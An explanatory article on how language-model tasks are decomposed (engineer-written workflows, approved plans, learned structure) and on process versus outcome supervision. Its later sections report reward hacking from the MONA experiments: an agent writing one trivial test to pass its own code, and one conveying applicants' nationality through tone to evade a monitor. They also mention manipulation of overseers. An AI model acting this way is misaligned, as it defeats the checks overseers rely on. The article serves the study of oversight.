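# Human-authored workflows, approved model plans and learned task structure

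## What a task decomposition is and the three ways to get one

A task decomposition is a division of a task into smaller steps, together with the rule for combining their results. Decomposition has become a practical question in artificial intelligence because large language models (programs trained to continue text, which can also call search engines and other software) now carry out tasks that take dozens or hundreds of actions, such as writing a research report or changing a large body of code. Every such run divides the work, and the division can come from three sources. Engineers can write it before anyone uses the system. The model can propose one for the specific task and wait for a person or another model to approve it. The model can also divide the work according to habits it learned in training, which nobody wrote down.

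Where the steps come from matters to anyone who wants to supervise the work as well as its product. Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps of the work, while outcome supervision means judging or rewarding only the final result. For example, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI trained models to spot errors in solutions to mathematics problems, some on feedback about the final answer and some on feedback about each step.

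OpenAI then compared the two methods by their outcomes, and process supervision did better. So developers can supervise a system's steps and still grade its end result. *PolicyGuide* (2026) combines both in one measure, counting an agent's run on a telecom support task as valid only if it reaches the right end state and passes every applicable check on procedure, such as diagnosing a fault before intervening. The system under study met this standard in 56.2% of 160 runs, and ReAct, a common agent design, in 17.5%. Developers can use the end grade only to check whether the procedure works, but if they feed it back into the steps through training, they change what the steps are optimised for.

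Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an applied machine learning lab, described the two approaches in April 2022 as the ends of a spectrum. At the process end, people can understand the decomposition and supervise the reasoning steps directly, while at the outcome end developers optimise the whole system on its final results. They argued for the process end on grounds of safety and usefulness, but expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

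### One question, three versions

Stuhlmüller and Byun's main example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt. The first step is to clarify what kind of iron the person means, what benefit they want, and how they will decide. The next is to search for candidate papers and screen each one. A study passes only if it addresses this question or a close one in a similar population, is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The last step is to synthesise the remaining studies into an answer or, if none remain, to relax the question and search again. They concede that this is "far from a great process", but it has everything a decomposition needs, including a loop and a rule for combining the screening results.

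Engineers can write this procedure as a program, which makes it a human-authored workflow. The program calls the language model for one small job at a time (is this a randomised trial?) and handles the discarding and the looping itself. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task, and Ought built a literature review workflow into Elicit, its research assistant. The engineers fix the structure before any reader types a question, so questions about iron and aspirin go through the same procedure. The structure is still fixed when the program loops. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workflow design for language models, counts a branch written in advance, such as retrying a failed retrieval once, as part of the fixed structure. An overseer can read the program before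 it runs and, if the program keeps its records, every screening answer afterwards. Someone who doubts the summary can find a study that the program discarded and check the answer that removed it.

With an approved plan, the model drafts the steps only after the reader types the question. Consumer research tools already work this way. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the model proposes a research plan that the user can review and modify before the research begins. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar sequence, with one button to edit the plan and another to start. For the iron question, the model might propose to find out who benefits from iron, collect recent trials, assess their quality, compare the side effects and summarise the findings. A reader who knows that her iron levels are normal might add a line restricting the search to people like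 her and approve the rest. The plan she approves sets the structure for this question only, shortly before the run.

She sees less detail than the engineers do. "Assess their quality" doesn't specify a threshold for bias or what happens to a study that falls short. A ChatGPT user can follow progress and interrupt during the run, and afterwards the report comes with citations and a history of the activity. Models are also trained to draft plans. Google trained its Gemini models to break a complex query into a plan of smaller sub-tasks. An approved plan therefore begins as learned behaviour, but it differs from other learned behaviour because an overseer can read it, and perhaps change it, before the run starts.

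The remaining version is an agent whose habits come from training on ratings of its reports. (An agent, loosely, is a language model that picks its own next action, over and over, until the task is done.) Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained one that chooses at each step whether to think, call a tool, cite a source or answer. A second model then judges the final answer $y$ to question $x$ against a list of criteria $r_k$ with weights $w_k$, giving each a mark $J$ of 0, 0.5 or 1:

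$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,J(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The searches and the screening do not appear in this formula, so reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent, shapes them only through their effect on $y$. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model on experts' preferences to write the criteria used to reward the research agent. At least three experts compared each pair of reports, and the pairs covered more than 5,000 queries.

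Given the iron question, such an agent may well discard weak trials and widen the search when it finds little, because reports produced that way scored higher in training. Nobody wrote a rule for discarding trials; the agent learned the tendency before it received the question, and it settles the order of steps only during the run. The overseer sees the report and a trace of the run, which includes the searches, the pages opened and any reasoning the model wrote out. If the agent never considers risk of bias, a careful reader of the trace can notice the omission but has no stated procedure to check the trace against.

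Agents whose task structure is entirely learned are hard to find. Shao and colleagues first trained their model to imitate about 16,000 example runs, which GPT-5 generated from a prompt that specified a search workflow. They also added separate rewards for format, search and citations. Lv and colleagues trained one of their agents inside a multi-agent workflow they had designed. Both agents therefore have some human-written structure as well as what they learned.

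Learned structure can also come from automated search, which tries many candidate workflows and keeps those that score best on sample tasks. AFlow, a method in the survey by Yue and colleagues, does this with graphs of typed operations. An overseer can read the resulting workflow before it runs, which is impossible with behavior stored in a model's weights. But each step is there because it raised a score, so the overseer has to work out what the step is for.

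Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template, the structure used in a particular run, and the trace of what happened in that run. This helps describe what an overseer can inspect and when. If engineers wrote the workflow in code, the overseer can inspect the template in advance. If the model submits a plan for approval, the overseer can inspect an outline of the run's structure in advance, but there may be no template behind it beyond the model's general planning skill. With a trained agent, the overseer may only ever get the trace.

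### Workflows, agents and the plans in between

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) proposes a distinction that maps onto part of this. It defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The engineers' iron program is a workflow, and the trained researcher is an agent.

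An approved plan has features of both a workflow and an agent. The model directs the process while drafting the plan, since no engineer anticipated the steps. Once the reader presses "start", the run follows a path set beforehand, as in a workflow. Anthropic's own categories have a similar borderline case. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks down the task, hands the pieces to other models and combines what they return. Anthropic lists this pattern among the workflows even though nobody defines the subtasks beforehand. Its agents may also stop at checkpoints for human feedback. The distinction between workflows and agents concerns who directs the process. Approval is supposed to settle a separate question, whether anyone judged the steps to be the right ones.

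### Four things that process supervision might guarantee

People recommend process supervision for different benefits. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and notes that Ought's version depends on different ingredients. At least four properties are involved: soundness, correct steps, adherence and local reward. In the iron review, any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

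A decomposition is sound if doing every step correctly gives the right result for the task at hand. Suppose the harm relevant to this reader takes ten years to appear, every available trial lasted twelve weeks, and the procedure admits only trials and meta-analyses of trials. A system with each step trained on its own merits could screen every paper faultlessly, in the prescribed order, and still report that iron is safe for her. Checking the steps against the procedure would not reveal the error, because it comes from the procedure itself. The same procedure might be sound for a question about short-term benefit, so soundness is relative to a task.

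Now suppose that someone repairs the procedure, and the model then mistakes an observational study for a randomised trial. The structure is sound, the run follows it, and training rewarded the screening step only for good screening, but the model got one step wrong. If the misread study happens to agree with the others, the final summary may still be correct, and a grade on the outcome would miss the error. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* makes the same distinction between errors in the final answer and errors in the reasoning, and notes that reasoning errors can be difficult to detect.

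Adherence is the degree to which a run carries out the steps of its stated decomposition. An executor (the model doing the steps) might skip the bias question for half the papers and do everything else well. The steps it performs are correct, the written procedure is as sound as before, and the rewards were local. But the answer was to be trusted because every included study had passed the bias check, and half of them were never checked.

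Local reward is harder to see, because it is a property of training and may not show in a given run. It means that a step is rewarded for its own quality and not for the final result. Developers would violate it if they trained the search step on readers' ratings of the finished summary. Ought mentions a real system like this, WebGPT, which learned search strategies that led to highly rated answers. When an overseer inspects the iron review, the queries may all be reasonable, the procedure sound, and the run faithful to it. But further training will favour queries that produce summaries readers like, and readers hoping for good news about iron may prefer summaries of favourable trials. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect the individual parts to gradually lose their meaning under this kind of optimisation, until nobody can interpret them in isolation. Karnofsky's version of process supervision, now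 also called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), is mainly about local reward. It rewards a step according to an overseer's judgement of where the step is likely to lead, not its actual consequences.

Local reward is compatible with grading the finished review, provided the grade stays out of the training of the steps.

### Who wrote the structure, and what holds a run to it

Knowing who wrote a structure does not tell an overseer whether runs will follow it. If the engineers paste their iron procedure into the model's prompt instead of coding it, the procedure is still theirs, but the model controls the order of the steps. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, call such a decomposition advisory, and call it enforced when software outside the model controls the order. In their experiments, adherence was higher when a server released the same written procedure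 one step at a time. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains that each control decision is a sample from the model's output, so a rule in the prompt makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Anthropic similarly warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the model reads their instruction files as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, it recommends a hook, a command that runs whatever the model decides.

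Fixed code can also enforce a structure that no engineer wrote, such as a workflow found by automated search or a model's own plan. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2 June 2026) announced a feature of this kind, released the week before. Claude writes a script for the task, the user can review the planned phases and the script before agreeing, and separate software then runs it. According to Anthropic, the script holds the loop, the branching and the intermediate results. For the iron question, such a script could assign one sub-agent to each study and drop every study for which the answer was "no". The code would guarantee that those studies were dropped, but not that each sub-agent had read its study properly.

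Software can also enforce a plan that nobody has approved. Claude Code does not show the approval prompt when it runs non-interactively, and a user can set a standing permission that lets every workflow start. The software will then execute the plan exactly as written, even though no person has read it.

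## The case for workflows written by engineers

The best argument for workflows that people wrote and understand concerns tasks whose results arrive too late to grade. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, name long-range forecasts, policy decisions, institutional planning and research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Nobody can train a system on the outcomes of its thirty-year forecasts, because the first outcome would take thirty years to arrive. But people already trust much work that has no track record. Archaeologists can never check the age of the first stone tools directly. They date the surrounding layer of sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic field, and they believe the result because they can follow each inference. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood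 its modules and the plan for deploying it.

An AI system can earn that kind of trust only if its task divides into short subtasks that each make sense on their own, an idea known as factored cognition. People must be able to demonstrate or judge those subtasks. They must also understand how the answers combine, so they can see that good answers to the subtasks make a good answer to the whole. Finally, the parts of the system must keep their roles, so nobody can later train them on the final result.

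The safety half of the argument depends on each part keeping its role. Developers can't write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would object to if we understood them", so they train on proxies such as ratings or profits. No proxy fully separates what is good from what looks good, and Ought expects that capable systems will eventually exploit the difference. A system might tamper with a sensor, for example, if that raises the score more easily than doing the job. Under what Ought calls "safety by construction", developers instead build and judge each part for its local role, so there is no final score to push up.

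A diagram can name every component of a system without making clear what each one represents. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has a part called a dynamics network, which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Its developers trained all the parts together to raise reward, so the dynamics network need not contain anything a person would recognise as the state of the game.

Ought explicitly claims local reward for these workflows, and it claims correct steps because people can judge short tasks. It assumes soundness, since the designers are supposed to have reasoned through the workflow. The argument has little to do with adherence, though writing a workflow as code provides much of it. The argument supports any decomposition that people understand, whoever writes it, and Ought even suggests that a system could scale better by dividing tasks itself. Engineers have the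 advantage of time, since they can study one procedure for weeks because it will serve thousands of questions.

A commenter on the forum version of Ought's post doubted that the parts would keep their roles, since whoever maintains such a system will face strong pressure to train it end to end. A reply pointed out that maintainers have a selfish reason to resist, because a system tuned only to its final results may misbehave in conditions unlike those in training. Ought concedes most of the objection and argues only that things will probably go well if most systems are largely process-based by the time AI transforms society, even if a little outcome-based optimisation remains.

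### Supervising a book summary one passage at a time

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a system that meets several of these conditions. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of oversight for tasks whose outputs are hard or slow for people to evaluate.

The decomposition follows a fixed rule. The model summarises any text that is short enough. If a text is too long, a program cuts it into pieces, the model summarises each piece, and the program joins the summaries into a new text and repeats the procedure. An average book gave about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or fragments of words). The program joined 10 to 13 passage summaries at a time, which gave about 20 summaries at the next level, and two more rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book. With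 each piece, the model also received as many summaries of the story so far as would fit, for context.

Hired reviewers first wrote summaries for the model, a version of GPT-3, to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and a second model learned from these choices to predict which summary a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning raised that predicted preference, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In the usual notation:

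$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the model's input, $y$ is the summary it writes, $r$ is the predicted preference, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The input is one passage or one batch of joined summaries, plus the earlier summaries given for context. The reward is local because the formula does not include the summary of the whole book, and Wu and colleagues passed no reward from one summarising task to another.

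The reviewers worked from the same short inputs. They took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Reading a whole book took more than twelve hours on average, and writing the summary took another hour. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, the reviewers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 full books.

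Evaluating the final summaries did require people to read the books. Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, and assigned two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Going by the average above, the reading took roughly a thousand hours. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

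Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those from any individual subtask. Many read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage with the request, and its summary said he asked for "her hand in marriage".

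The review procedure was poorly suited to catching an error like this, because reviewers judged each summary against the model's direct input, which above the lowest level was other summaries, not the book. If the marriage proposal reached the next level, a summary that repeated it would be faithful to its input, and even a careful reviewer would have no reason to mark it down. Wu and colleagues would have liked reviewers to check the original text when needed, but decided against it because their models could read so little at once, and because it would have complicated their software and made the reviewers' task harder.

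Other losses involve no error at any step. Suppose a novel builds resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Every summary can reasonably leave them out, and the finished summary will miss a main theme of the book. For such a book, the procedure is unsound even if the model and the reviewers do everything right. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned decomposition might fix some of their problems, but perhaps not this one.

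Local reward still relied on a stand-in for a summary's quality, which was whether reviewers preferred it. Earlier work had found a bias towards longer summaries, so Wu and colleagues asked reviewers to judge each summary relative to its length. At one point, reinforcement learning also produced a model that strongly favoured summaries in which somebody "reflects". They describe this as a loss of variety, and they went back to starting each new round from a model trained by imitation. Reviewers' preferences can still be gamed, but a verbal tic in one paragraph is much less worrying than a corrupted sensor, so Ought can still argue that local measures limit the damage.

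### Repairing a workflow from its traces

Ought applied the idea to Elicit, its research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers can improve a workflow. They start with a very simple division of the task and run it on papers for which they already have the correct answers. When an answer is wrong, they use the trace of the run to find the step responsible and rewrite it, often by dividing it further. Then they run the whole set again. To make this practical, Ought built a viewer called ICE, which shows the exact prompt and output of every call to the language model, even in runs with thousands of calls.

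Elicit's existing method had two steps. A ranking model picked the paragraph of a paper that seemed most relevant to the question, and a language model answered from that paragraph. One test was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The method misclassified 14 of 48 trials. The traces showed that all 14 had used a placebo, but the ranking model had failed to find the passage that stated this most clearly. The developers replaced the method with a procedure closer to how they read a paper themselves. It examines the groups in the trial, separately assesses what each paragraph implies about a placebo, and combines the results.

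They also tried to extract how well participants had stuck to their treatment, which trial reports call adherence (no relation to a run's adherence to its workflow). Here they kept the two steps and improved both. The new first step selects several paragraphs instead of one, by measuring how unlikely the language model finds the statement that the answer is missing from each. The second step shows the model a few answers written by experts before it writes its own. Reppert and colleagues then took this version to QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on language processing, to see whether it would work in another field. The accuracy figures all come from test items that the developers had held back:

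| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report participants' adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these samples are small. The improvement in placebo descriptions, for example, was from 5 correct answers out of 20 to 13. On the yes-or-no question about placebos, a short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% without any language model. It scored only 10% on the descriptions, so the elaborate workflow helped far more on the harder question.

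Both projects are now dated. The GPT-3 models in the book project could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read far more, which removes one reason for splitting up the book, but a person still needs twelve hours to read it. Wu, Ouyang and Leike, three members of that team, also worked on a 2022 paper in which models write critiques to help human evaluators without dividing the task. OpenAI's 2023 work on mathematics kept the feedback on each step, but the model wrote the steps itself.

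Reppert and colleagues expected models eventually to write the decompositions, analyse the errors and adapt the programs themselves, while people could still in principle understand how the work gets done. Claude does the first of these with Anthropic's 2026 feature, writing a workflow script for the task at hand. In many other areas, less structured systems have overtaken fixed pipelines.

### When the same mistake repeats

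A fixed workflow repeats a fault whenever the same conditions recur. On the adherence task, Elicit's old method wrongly reported 51 times that the paper did not mention adherence, and all 51 errors came from the step that selected the paragraph. A user who checked by running the question again, or by comparing results with a colleague who also used Elicit, would probably have seen the same answer. Two people reviewing papers by hand might make different mistakes, so comparing their results could reveal errors.

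A good overall score can also hide a recurring fault. The new placebo workflow had one branch that looked for a placebo group and then checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. Whenever this branch found a placebo group, it also concluded that participants might know, so it always ended in "unclear". This happened even in the example that Reppert and colleagues print, where the placebo came in an identical bottle. The other branch, which went through the paper paragraph by paragraph, produced almost all of the improvement to 98% accuracy. The developers discovered this only when they read the traces.

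A fixed workflow can also mishandle cases that its engineers did not foresee. It won't necessarily stop, because some existing rule usually applies. In the simplified version of the placebo workflow, the paragraph branch answers "no" if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo. That is reasonable for a paper about a single trial, but some papers report one trial that used a placebo and another that did not. Taken literally, the rule would answer "no" for the first trial because of a sentence about the second. Reppert and colleagues knew that such papers exist, but the printed procedure has no step for separating the trials. The book system had similar trouble with novels that jump between timelines, because its rule cuts the text in page order.

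The final result can be wrong even when people can check every step, as with the resentment that disappears from the book summary. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues of a related weakness. When a language model had answered every sub-question of a larger question correctly, it still got the larger question wrong about 40% of the time. Asking the model to write out its reasoning made this less common. Engineers can use code instead of the model to combine some of the answers, but then the rule for combining them has to be right.

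Factories show that people can divide some very large jobs extremely well. But as a general strategy for supervising AI, workflows written by engineers require almost every subtask to divide well, because a single one that doesn't can spoil the result. Wu and colleagues had every reason to hope that tasks would be suitable for this approach, but they say that determining which ones are is an open problem.

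Defenders of fixed workflows reasonably reply that a mistake repeated in every run is easier to find and needs repair only once. The adherence task supports this, because all 51 misses passed through the same step and the developers therefore knew where to look. They could also estimate how much a repair would improve accuracy. When they supplied the right paragraphs themselves and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. If the system had divided each paper differently, they would have had to work out what 51 separate failures had in common.

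"Only once" is too optimistic, because a repair can introduce new errors. The final version of the adherence workflow reduced total errors from 64 to 40, and wrong reports that a paper did not mention adherence fell from 51 to 18. But claims to have found information that wasn't there rose from 6 to 12, answers with irrelevant material rose from 1 to 6, and answers to the wrong question rose from 0 to 4. A repair can also help one task and hurt another. When the developers added a step that filled in missing context for each paragraph, accuracy at listing experiments rose from 55% to 65%, while accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54%. Developers therefore need to retest everything that uses the workflow after each repair, and the repair doesn't correct reports that readers have already relied on.

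The more serious condition is that somebody has to notice the mistake. Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer. For each trial paper, two contract workers each wrote an answer, and an Ought employee settled on the final version, often after substantial changes. This is a sensible way to build a tool for reading papers, but Ought originally recommended process supervision above all for tasks where no such answers exist. An error in a procedure for making thirty-year forecasts could recur for a long time before anyone noticed it.

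One way around this is to find a workflow's faults on tasks with known answers, then use the repaired workflow where the answers are unknown. The QASPER result gives this some support, since the best methods for medical trials were also the best for papers on language processing. But both tasks involve finding something a paper states, which is very different from forecasting.

The alternative is to judge the steps by their own logic. Ought's earlier experiment, *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (2020), tested whether people can do this for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People who judged the claim alone did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. People who judged separate steps did better, and exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step. Ought reports success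 only for some arguments and warns of methodological limitations. People can therefore sometimes catch a bad step without knowing the right answer, but the experiment did not test arguments as long as a policy analysis or a literature review.

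## The case for plans that a model proposes and an overseer approves

Engineers can spend weeks on a workflow that thousands of people will use, but many tasks come up only once. A programmer moving an old payment system to a new supplier needs to divide the work in a way that fits that system, and nobody will write and test a workflow for a single run. A general workflow may fit the job badly, so somebody has to draw up a plan on the spot.

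A model can divide a task into steps, because doing so is itself a subtask, with a request as input and a list of steps as output. The list is usually short enough to read, and someone who could not have written the plan may still be able to judge it. She may also know things that neither the engineers nor the model could know. For example, the reader who asked about iron supplements knew that her iron levels were normal, and adding one line about this to the plan could redirect every search that followed.

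By approving a plan, an overseer can authorize many actions at once. If an agent will open two hundred web pages, approving each one separately could take longer than doing the research, but reading an eight-line plan takes a minute. The overseer also sees the plan before the work begins, so correcting a misunderstanding means changing a sentence rather than discarding an afternoon's work.

"Approval" can mean permission for a single run or a reward during training. A user who presses "start" gives permission, which doesn't change the model, and can stop a bad plan by withholding it. A developer who scores plans during training gives a reward, which changes the plans the model will propose in future. This can make bad plans rarer, but it can also make them more persuasive.

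### What the user sees before a run starts

Coding agents such as Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent can read a project but not change it. The agent writes a plan of its proposed edits, and the user accepts it, rejects it or asks for another. A programmer who knows the project can check the plan against the files it names. The research plans that OpenAI and Google let users edit are harder to check, because the agent has not yet read the sources its answer will depend on.

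Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes a system that browses the web, runs code and reads files. Users can change the system's plan in a plan editor or comment on it before the system acts. During the run, they can pause the agent, give it feedback in ordinary language, or take over the browser and demonstrate what they want. Magentic-UI also asks for separate approval before any action that may be irreversible.

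That extra request is useful because a plan leaves many details undecided. Someone who approves "order the replacement parts" has not seen the supplier, quantity or price, which appear only once the agent has filled the basket. Approval of the plan guarantees only that a person had the chance to object to its outline. The plan may still be unsound, and the agent may depart from it during a run.

### Splitting one approval into small decisions

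A user without technical training may approve a long plan only because she can't find anything wrong with it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) give such users smaller decisions to make. In their task, the user types a short request for a website, such as a recipe-sharing platform, and the system has to produce the kind of requirements document that professional developers work from.

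The model divides the document into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. At each leaf, it asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, or by saying that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The model condenses her answers into a preference, adds it to the earlier ones and revises the rest of the tree before moving on. For a university website, it asked a user to rank goals such as finding information quickly, reaching internal systems and attracting applicants. The user is mostly deciding what to build rather than how to build it, but she is still reshaping a decomposition that the model proposed.

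Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 cases based on real websites. A language model wrote a requirements document for each site, which stood for the user's true wishes. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert who had those wishes and answered the questions. A third model then counted the share of the individual requirements that the finished document met:

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Open-ended dialogue | Small decisions |
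|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline gain of 54% is the best result, in which Gemini was used to compare the method with open-ended dialogue. The figure is doubtful because the published scores for the five parts of the document average about 0.40 for dialogue and 0.53 for the method, which would be a gain of 31%. With Claude, the method barely beat a coding agent that asked the user no questions.

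There is little evidence from human users. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as the user answered more questions. In one session, about a tool for monitoring a website's speed, the user settled two of three questions by accepting the recommended option. Accepting a recommendation takes very little effort, but it is hard to say that the user, rather than the model, made those decisions. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

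They then used the user's answers as a reward to train the model that asks the questions. In a test with GPT-5, penalising the share of "don't care" answers raised the score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding a reward for the quality of the finished document raised it to 0.655, and adding an evaluator's verdict on each new preference raised it to 0.659. In the configuration used for training, the reward for the finished document did not help (0.532 against 0.536 without it), while the verdict on each preference brought the score to 0.559. So it is unclear from this experiment how much rewarding the quality of the finished document improves the questions.

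### Training on approval alone

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *MONA* (2025) that for sufficiently capable systems, the final result should not feed back into training at all. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might write an easy test and then pass it.

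Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r_T\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a$ is a possible action and $r(s_i,a)$ is its immediate reward. The sum in square brackets adds up the rewards of all later steps, from $r_{i+1}$ to the last one, $r_T$, with $\gamma$ discounting those that come later, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over what might happen. That sum is what makes the agent plan ahead. An action that earns nothing now is still worth taking if it leads to high rewards later, and training can find such actions whether or not anybody understands why they work. MONA replaces the sum with a forecast:

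$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards do not change the score of an earlier action. The agent can still take steps that help only much later, but only because the overseer could see that they might. For a plan, this means the overseer scores how promising it looks and does not revise that score, whatever the result of the run.

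Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show how this changes incentives. At each step, an ordinary agent gains by influencing every later situation and reward. A MONA agent gains only by influencing the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for it, one of which is the approval itself. The agent therefore still has a reason to make a step look better than it is. In *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Steven Byrnes expects that under such training the agent's explanations would become more elaborate and gradually turn into manipulation, or even disinformation where the overseer can't check. He considers this much less bad than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

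MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues tell designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. This limits how much one approval can safely cover. They also do not guarantee that MONA prevents hacks that span several steps. Training no longer rewards such hacks, but an agent could still stumble into one or have goals that training did not intend.

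### Three experiments with identical feedback

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA. Both agents received the same reward for each step, and they differed only in whether training also credited earlier steps for later rewards.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage, and the code's score depended mainly on the share of tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned any list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs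 of each method, MONA received less of the measured reward but did better on independent tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it was already too good for training to improve it.

In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher with almost no penalties, because its summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. For example,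 it described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but described an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

The researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training, so the agent may not have learned to use tone to evade the monitor. When they mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality in one experiment, the ordinary agent still conveyed it through tone. Either way, feedback on every step did not prevent the hack in the programming task or the loan task, because the final reward could still influence the first step.

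The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA team's released data on the original runs, so its figures are not an independent replication. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

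MONA's near-perfect result is less surprising because Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent performed well only if some later rewards also counted towards each action. Counting an intermediate amount of later reward still avoided hacking, even with a lot of noise, but counting too much brought the camera-blocking back. Developers with a poor approver therefore have more reason to use the outcome rewards that MONA was meant to remove.

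Heath replaced the perfect approver with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once.

### Why the approval has to come before the result

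An overseer would like to see how a plan turns out before scoring it. Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The agent in training received no reward for its own later decisions, but it still learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the frozen model's decision and therefore the approval.

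In the safest form of approval they describe, the overseer judges whether a step would help her finish the task herself, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. They generally prefer that she forecast how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. If she instead played out the whole task and scored each step by the final reward, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

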